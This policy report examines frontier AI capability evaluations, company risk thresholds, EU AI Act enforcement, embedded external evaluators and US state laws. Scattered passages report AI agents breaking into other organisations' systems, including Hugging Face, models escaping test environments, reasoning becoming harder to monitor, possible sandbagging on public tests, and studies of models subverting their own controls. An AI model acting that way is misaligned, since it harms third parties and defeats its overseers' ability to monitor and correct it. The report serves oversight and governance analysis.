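No company can do the equivalent in biology, since that would mean helping a novice make a real pathogen. Decisions about this risk therefore depend much more on ruling it out, which gets harder as models improve. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed the 22.1% threshold on the virology test, so another pass provided almost no information about the new model.

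Developers can still use a test with no clear pass mark by comparing each model with the last one. Anthropic did this with a set of "creative biology" questions. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 had scored 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error. Anthropic took this as weak evidence against a big jump in ability, but warned that gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important threshold. If every model were 10% better than the one before and each looked "comparable", the eighth successor would be more than twice as good as the original. The Code limits this drift in its shortcut for "similarly safe" models by requiring that the older model either went through a full assessment itself or was on the market before the Code came out.

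By April 2026 Anthropic had few easy-to-run tests left that could rule anything out. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Anthropic could still look for acceleration in the trend of past results, which it describes as noisy and backward-looking, and ask its own staff what the model was good and bad at, which it describes as subjective.

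### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 the policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without having established that the model could give that level of help.

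Anthropic set all the thresholds itself, in some cases using results from outside experts. These were the main results with a defined threshold:

| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a plan to acquire a bioweapon, with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times better is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
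| Long virology task 2, five attempts | The same | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that works and evades screening | Success for at least one pathogen | None |

Taken separately, the results on the first virology task suggest danger, those on the second are inconclusive, and those on the other three are on the safe side of their thresholds.

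The planning trial's ratio of 2.53 was below the limit that Anthropic had called acceptable, but it was uncertain. Plans scored 25% on average without the model and 63% with it, each with a margin of 13 points, from groups of only eight to ten people. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold improvement, the upper threshold, because with a control score of 25%, even a perfect plan would score only four times higher. Anthropic rightly judged that 2.53 was too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

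Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked exactly how Anthropic had got from its tests to its decision. Much of the answer is that the policy required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards unless it could determine that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains. Mixed results were therefore enough to require the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, improved plans by a factor of only 1.70, and Anthropic concluded that it did not need them.

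Other considerations mattered too. Some of the outside experts who tried to misuse Opus 4 found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also decided, before it knew the results, to prepare the safeguards for its next top model so that it could start improving them early. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not sure the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out.

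The precaution also had fairly small drawbacks. It relied mainly on classifiers, separate models that check inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. They required a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft, including limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. A company that publishes its weights could not take the same precautions.

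Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but it never got a clear result, even with better tests. In April 2026, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, had passed a very similar threshold. By July, it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having the relevant capability and keeping the protections in place.

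### The restricted release of Claude Mythos, April 2026

The Mythos decision was based on much clearer test results, but not on any threshold. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in real software, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of the system card's cyber section. The decision rested mainly on Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

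Anthropic released the model only to selected partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and committed $100 million in usage credits. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The assessment under that policy covered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and found that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy and the scores therefore gave no reason to expect a restricted release.

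The Code requires signatories to define tiers for cyber offence in their Frameworks. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but this is not evidence of a breach, because the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators. Without a threshold in the voluntary policy, Anthropic made the most consequential release decision of early 2026 by judgement, after seeing the results. It chose caution, but the policy would also have allowed the opposite decision.

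Time was the other main consideration, because a restricted release lets defenders repair their software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that cheap models with strong cyber capabilities were "around the corner". The case for withholding a model is therefore temporary, and how long it holds depends on how quickly the partners find and fix flaws and how soon a competitor catches up.

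Anthropic later moved from withholding the model to releasing it in two versions: Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards that block high-risk work, and Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners with those safeguards lifted. The arrangement was still in place for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which only vetted organisations can use.

OpenAI reached a similar result in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra to the public despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity. With the normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% for vetted defenders with special access.

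### Refusals in the GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026

OpenAI had a different problem with Astra's biology tests. The company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and Astra refused many of the test questions. A refusal does not show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI reports two scores for each test, one that gives no credit for refusals and one that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

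| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals get no credit | Refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The method changes the outcome only on the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and the adjustment adds 16 more. Astra would have needed to answer ten of those 16 correctly to reach the threshold. Guessing at random among the four options would have given it about four correct answers and a score of 70%.

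SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions from its scores. On the tacit knowledge test, this method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. OpenAI's result is therefore reasonable here, although it assumes the worst.

The thresholds, which OpenAI calls "indicative", come from the scores of human experts. Astra exceeded them on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High and released it with the matching safeguards. High is the level for models that can give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI also drew on expert red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. It considers two of the three tests that Astra passed to be close to saturation and may retire them.

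Without the adjustment, Astra would have passed two tests instead of three. OpenAI gives no minimum number in its explanation, so readers can't tell whether two would have led to a different rating. Astra's failure on the one remaining test doesn't rule out the danger, because the threshold is a score that only a fifth of the PhD scientists reached. A model can be worse than most scientists at correcting a protocol and still be very useful to a beginner.

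In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena uses this case to argue that providers present value judgements as technical method. Counting refusals as correct is a decision to risk overrating a model rather than miss a danger. She finds that defensible, but wants the next version of the Code to include a public list of the points where providers make such choices, so that they have to declare and explain each one. Readers can already check the effect of this choice because OpenAI published both scores. Her list would be more useful for choices that published scores don't reveal, such as how many tests a model must pass before its rating changes.

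Counting refusals as successes also means that a model that refused everything would score 100%, so better safety training can look like greater ability. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the resulting jumps in score to that training. The adjusted scores are therefore a poor measure of progress from one model to the next, and they can never be used to rule out dangerous ability in a model that refuses often.

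A direct solution is to test a version of the model without the refusals. OpenAI did this for its next level, Critical, which covers helping experts create new threats. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the version without refusals scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI used the higher score, which is sensible because removing refusals evidently doesn't always raise a score. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests for this level, so these harder tests can still be used to rule out Critical capability.

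### Three companies' rules for biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written rules for this risk. The entries for Google DeepMind describe the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known weapons | Meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
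| Higher level | Significant help, for instance to expert teams, with new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Helping an expert develop a new, highly dangerous threat, or doing all the work without people | None |
| Role of test scores | Evidence for an overall judgement | "Indicative" thresholds for each test | Alert thresholds that prompt a closer look |
| Who decides | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

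The first levels are similar in substance, and none is numerical. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both placed their leading models at the first level but not the higher one.

They differ more in how they reach these decisions. Anthropic has moved furthest from numerical thresholds. In 2025 its system card included limits such as 2.8 times and 80%, and listed which results would rule a danger in or out. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, still requires it to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but puts more weight on an overall assessment of the risk. Anthropic now places less emphasis on ruling dangers in or out. It may also examine a threshold in less detail if the relevant safeguards are already in place.

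OpenAI still uses numerical thresholds, but setting them requires judgement. It says choosing a threshold was difficult for three of the four tests at the Critical level, and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The thresholds are provisional. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to be reached before a model reaches the capability level itself, and the company makes its decision after further analysis.

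There is a good case for relying more on judgement, since a threshold on a saturated test is of little use and the limits in Anthropic's planning trial show that a company can choose a number badly. But outsiders can't check an overall impression the way they can check whether 2.53 is below 2.8. Judgement also makes it easier for a company that wants to release a model to find reasons to do so.

Relying on judgement may be hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires tiers to be measurable. "Significant help" is measurable only if the provider says which results would count as significant. The Model Report partly helps, because the provider must describe in it the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for release would no longer hold. Even when the original decision was a matter of judgement, the AI Office could check a condition such as "if a laboratory trial finds that the model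 doubles novices' success rate", but not one as vague as "if new evidence emerges".

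## Verifying what providers report

A provider chooses most of the tests in its Model Report, runs them and writes up the results. The AI Office can accept the report, ask for more information, or test the model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider that misleads it.

### The AI Office's powers

The Act sets out four steps. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of the first three.

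1. Request information (Article 91). The Commission can ask for the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. For a benchmark score, that could mean the settings, the transcripts and the result on every question. If the provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
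2. Evaluate the model (Article 92). If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so. The provider has to give access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code.
3. Ask for corrective measures (Article 93). The Commission can ask the provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation; to mitigate a systemic risk; or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
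4. Impose a fine (Article 101). The ceiling is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) explains. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The model doesn't have to be dangerous. Refusing an information request is enough, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes, and so is giving a misleading answer.

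Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Alarming documents alone don't meet that condition, so the AI Office's capacity to run tests limits how often the Commission can ask for better safeguards.

That capacity is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Suppose four people need 20 business days, the period the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, to test one model for one of the four named risks. If all 36 staff did nothing else, nine teams could complete 99 such tests in a working year of 220 days. That is enough to test about 25 models once for all four risks, which matches Erben and colleagues' lowest projection for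 the number of models above the compute threshold. Outside experts can add capacity, but the unit also has to read providers' reports.

The Office therefore needs help deciding where to look. The scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model belongs in the upper tier. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to use its powers. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on general-purpose models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

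Whistleblowers may be the best source on selective reporting. If a provider tested ten versions of a model and reported only the most convenient result, no outside test of the released version would reveal the other nine results, but several employees would know about them.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. The Commission's account fits that date. In an interview published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

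The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. They covered:

- how the companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some had not published the training data summary that even the lower tier requires.

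Virkkunen named no recipients in August. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, Inside IT reported. The AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntarily supplied documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. That report linked the requests to break-ins by the two companies' AI agents at other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The topics Virkkunen listed in October closely match those of August, so she was probably describing the same requests.

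The Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarises these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, based on a report by the news service Rapporteur.

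As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have only requested information, with no sign of an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure under Article 93 or a fine. In an open letter in the same newsletter, three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

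The Commission has at least threatened to go further. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it is normal to start by asking questions. But the Commission may also face a legal obstacle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The doubt probably comes from the Act's exclusion for research and prototyping before release. If that exclusion applies, the Commission could find it hardest to act on the incidents that worry it most. The argument for applying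 the exclusion is weaker if the company also sells the model.

### Rerunning benchmarks and keeping questions hidden

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) distinguishes a provider's auditability from an outsider's independent capacity to check, and points out that adding documents to a process the provider controls need not increase that capacity. Self-assessment is also the norm elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen jurisdictions, but only two binding evaluation duties that apply to the company that built the model, one in Article 55 of the AI Act and one in South Korean law.

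The easiest independent check is to rerun a public benchmark. Anyone with access to the model can do this without the provider's cooperation, and it catches mistakes such as the token limit that sharply lowered DeepSeek-R1's score.

The Office would have to allow for chance before accusing anyone of misreporting. GPT-4o, for example, scored 43.9% on GPQA-diamond. Assuming again that half of the variance comes from the model answering differently from one run to the next, only that half matters here, because both tests use the same questions. At the usual 95% level, the provider's score and the Office's could then differ by up to 6.9 points by chance if each came from a single run, or 4.0 points if each averaged three runs. A larger gap would justify asking for the provider's settings and transcripts under Article 91, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty.

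Rerunning a benchmark through the public service can also understate what a model is able to do. GPT-6 Astra's normal safeguards, for instance, block nearly all requests to write a working attack, although the model completes most of them for vetted defenders. An official who tested only the public version would learn how well the safeguards work but very little about the model's underlying ability. To measure that ability, the Office needs the kind of access that Article 92 lets it demand.

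Rerunning a public test does not detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will do well every time. Testing with hidden questions can detect it, and can also expose a provider that trained its model to fail the public questions.

Comparing a model's scores on public and hidden questions reliably takes many questions. If the model's true success rate is 85%, chance alone could produce a gap of 7 points between 200 public and 200 hidden questions. That is nearly as large as the biggest drop Zhang and colleagues found when they gave models newly written school mathematics problems. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the gap from chance could be about 3 points.

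Keeping the questions hidden is difficult because a commercial model normally runs on servers that the provider controls, so the provider could record the questions when the Office sends them. Unless the Office has an enforceable promise that the provider will not keep or train on the questions, or can run the model itself on a secure computer, it should use each set only once. Hidden tests are therefore best reserved for a few important claims, especially where a provider relies on a low score to avoid stronger safeguards.

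### Independent external evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own testing. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, and for a provider that searched early and found nobody suitable. A strict definition of "qualified" keeps out weak evaluators, but if very few organisations meet it, more providers can claim the second exception.

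The AI Office is working on a definition of qualified independent external evaluators. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and it published its response to their comments in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts were mostly positive but had some concerns and asked for clarifications, including on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its views may still change.

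A well-qualified evaluator can do little without good access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outside evaluators often get limited model access, little information and little time. The Code asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Developers also decide who gets access, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, according to the literature reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Some researchers have proposed a legal safe harbour for such work.

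#### Anthropic and the UK institute

A dispute in September 2026 showed how easily a developer can withdraw voluntary access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the Institute would not get access to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

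The break with OpenAI was temporary, since the Institute had tested both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Even so, Anthropic left the Institute, one of the most experienced testers of cyber capabilities, out of testing for a model that Oral (2026) describes in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* as the company's most capable in cybersecurity and biology.

The AI Office has stronger formal powers, because a provider that refuses it access under Article 92 risks a fine. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so a company that offers a model only in the United States may be able to withhold it from the Office as well. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations. An attack using such a model could still hit European computers.

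### Embedded evaluation

Most external evaluators test a nearly finished model through a programming interface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, also notes that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Even a perfect score on a test of the model does not measure whether anyone reads the alerts when an internal agent misbehaves.

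In an embedded evaluation, the outsiders work inside the company for an extended period, with access like that of employees. Three engagements show how far this had got by November 2026:

| Evaluator and company | Period | Size | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | Six days on site | How agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident |
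| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI and its collaborators, describes two evaluation engagements. The first found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, which is good evidence that the method can work. The second was less satisfactory because the evaluators could not query the model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The paper also makes the most detailed proposal for what should come next.

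They recommend starting with three areas: how a company monitors its internal agents, which permissions and security controls restrict those agents, and whether its models are aligned throughout their development. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. They would stay year-round because a company's models and safeguards change too fast for an annual visit, and they would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not unflattering findings. Serious problems the company left unresolved would go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

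The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for much the same access. It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the GovAI paper, signed the letter, so the two documents are not entirely independent. The Forum regards embedding as an addition to other oversight, not a replacement.

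OpenAI's November programme, which includes the Apollo pilot, falls short of these proposals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements with four assessors but argues that they don't provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo's access is "scoped", meaning limited to agreed areas. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. That right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether the evaluators found no problem or had no opportunity to look for one.

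#### Confidentiality, independence and cost

Companies' most obvious worry is that an evaluator will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, or uncover something that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures are sensible, and other industries use similar ones, but supervision conflicts with the candid one-on-one conversations with staff that the Forum's letter asks for. An employee is less likely to admit that a test was badly run if a manager is listening.

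Independence is harder to secure. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations belong to one network, with overlapping staff and board members, funding from effective altruism charities and close ties to the industry. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The field is small, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, is also the first author of the capability score that the Joint Research Centre published.

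Shared funders and old jobs make evaluators more likely to have the same blind spots, so hiring several of them would add less than it seems, though these ties don't show that any finding is wrong. The letter's test of independence doesn't fully address this. It rules out evaluators that a frontier company owns, governs or does other significant business with, as well as payments that depend on the findings. It calls on evaluators to disclose and mitigate other conflicts, but doesn't specifically exclude former employees or organisations that rely on the same donors. The AI Office's planned scoring could set stricter limits, but there are so few experienced evaluators that this would leave very few to choose from.

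Embedding also takes a lot of skilled people. Placing six-person teams like Apollo's at six companies would require 36 people, as many as the AI Office's whole evaluation unit. The companies' own engineers would also have to spend time answering questions, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could slow or displace other work. They propose standard contracts and a dedicated contact person at each company to reduce the burden. If the aim is only to check whether a score is accurate, a hidden benchmark takes far less effort. Embedding is worth the effort when the evidence exists only inside the company, such as how unreleased models behave or how the company responds to an alarm.

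The AI Office has not yet decided what it wants from embedded evaluators. It will hold an online workshop in January 2027, and the European Commission asks in its *Call for participants* who should grade the evaluators, whether they should see internal-only models and training data, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact a report. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Using public officials would avoid the problem of shared private funders, but the EU would have to find the staff.

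### Judgements that access does not expose

Martino Lena accepts that regulators need access but thinks that, even with it, they will miss an important kind of evidence. Providers decide what counts as safe, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions are partly value judgements, and an outside expert who checks a provider's work still checks it against the provider's own standards.

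Besides OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes, she cites its release of GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. An embedded evaluator could measure how much harder monitoring had become, but no measurement can determine how much loss is acceptable, and OpenAI currently decides that for itself.

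Her third example is Anthropic, which withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute and committed to embedded evaluators a few days later. She accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that in each case the public's safety depended on a company's goodwill and commercial interests.

The AI Office would maintain the public list of these judgements that she wants, organised by stage from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers could still decide for themselves, but the Office could compare their answers. If five companies stopped testing only after two independent teams had failed to find a problem, and a sixth stopped after one, the Office would know to question the sixth.

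The form would be cheaper than embedding evaluators and would not require access to trade secrets. It would also help with a problem left by the Code, which lets companies set different thresholds on the same test. However, a provider could fill in the form with stock phrases, and the Office would still have to use Article 91 to get a real explanation. Embedded evaluators could help because they may see the discussions behind a decision. The AI Evaluator Forum wants them to be free to report where they disagree with the conclusions of the company's staff. Such disagreements would often reveal a judgement that the company had presented as a technical result.

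## How governments outside the EU use capability tests

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, test it and ask for its recall. Most governments outside the EU have less power over developers or use their power for other purposes. US states leave the testing to developers. The British and US federal institutes rely largely on developers' cooperation, and China tests what a chatbot says before the public can use it.

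| Regime | What brings a model under the rules | Who tests it | What a result can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation, for which benchmarks count | The provider, outside evaluators and, if it chooses, the AI Office | Safeguards, restriction or recall |
| California (SB 53) | Compute above 10^26; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | The developer | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
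| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Much the same as California | The developer | Much the same as California |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Compute above a figure set by decree | The developer | A ministry's order to correct the problem |
| China (generative AI measures) | A public service that could influence opinion | The provider or a hired assessor, then officials | Refusal of permission to launch |
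| United Kingdom | No law; the developer agrees to a test | The AI Security Institute | Advice to the developer and the government |
| United States (federal) | No law; the developer agrees, or anyone can download the model | A centre in the Commerce Department | Advice and published comparisons |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that figure. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model also appears not to be covered, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties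 apply only to large developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. By the day it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not name any benchmark or set capability thresholds of its own.

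A test result therefore has legal consequences only through the developer's own promises. Suppose a company promises in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to any model that scores at least 60% on a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 65% and the company releases it without those safeguards, the company has broken the law and the state's Attorney General can sue. If the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards for highly capable models", the same release would probably be lawful. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Public scrutiny discourages this to some extent, since a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

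The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the AI Act. The bad publicity would probably cost such a company more than the fine.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models a company uses only internally. A developer's framework has to cover them, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. By default, the developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months. The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a "catastrophic" event means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a company's agent broke into another firm's systems and did $10 million of damage but hurt nobody, the company would probably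 have to report it only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

The reasoning behind SB 53 is that companies know the most about their models, so they should design the safety practices and disclose evidence that the government can verify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, supports this approach but says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. SB 53 gives the state no equivalent of Article 92, so officials currently have little with which to check a company's account.

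New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with amendments that bring it much closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law identifies large developers by revenue instead of compute.

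Unlike its counterpart in California, New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules as well as enforce the law, so it could in principle tell developers how to present their test results. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The final law omits the third-party audit requirement in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

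### The attempts at a federal override

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its future depends partly on Congress. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

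In Congress, a House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

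By December the three main proposals had changed direction, and none would override stronger state laws. No federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act for now.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest national law to the EU's rules for the upper tier. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold, and to submit the results to the science ministry. Lawmakers left the threshold to a decree so that the ministry could change it without an amendment to the Act. The ministry's 2025 draft decree proposed 10^26 FLOP.

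A poor test result does not by itself break the law. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

Korea has the same problem as California, which is that the company decides how to assess its own model. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from Europe, the United States and Asia, and found that rules on risk assessment were often detailed about structure but gave companies too little guidance on how to carry out the assessments.

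### China's content test

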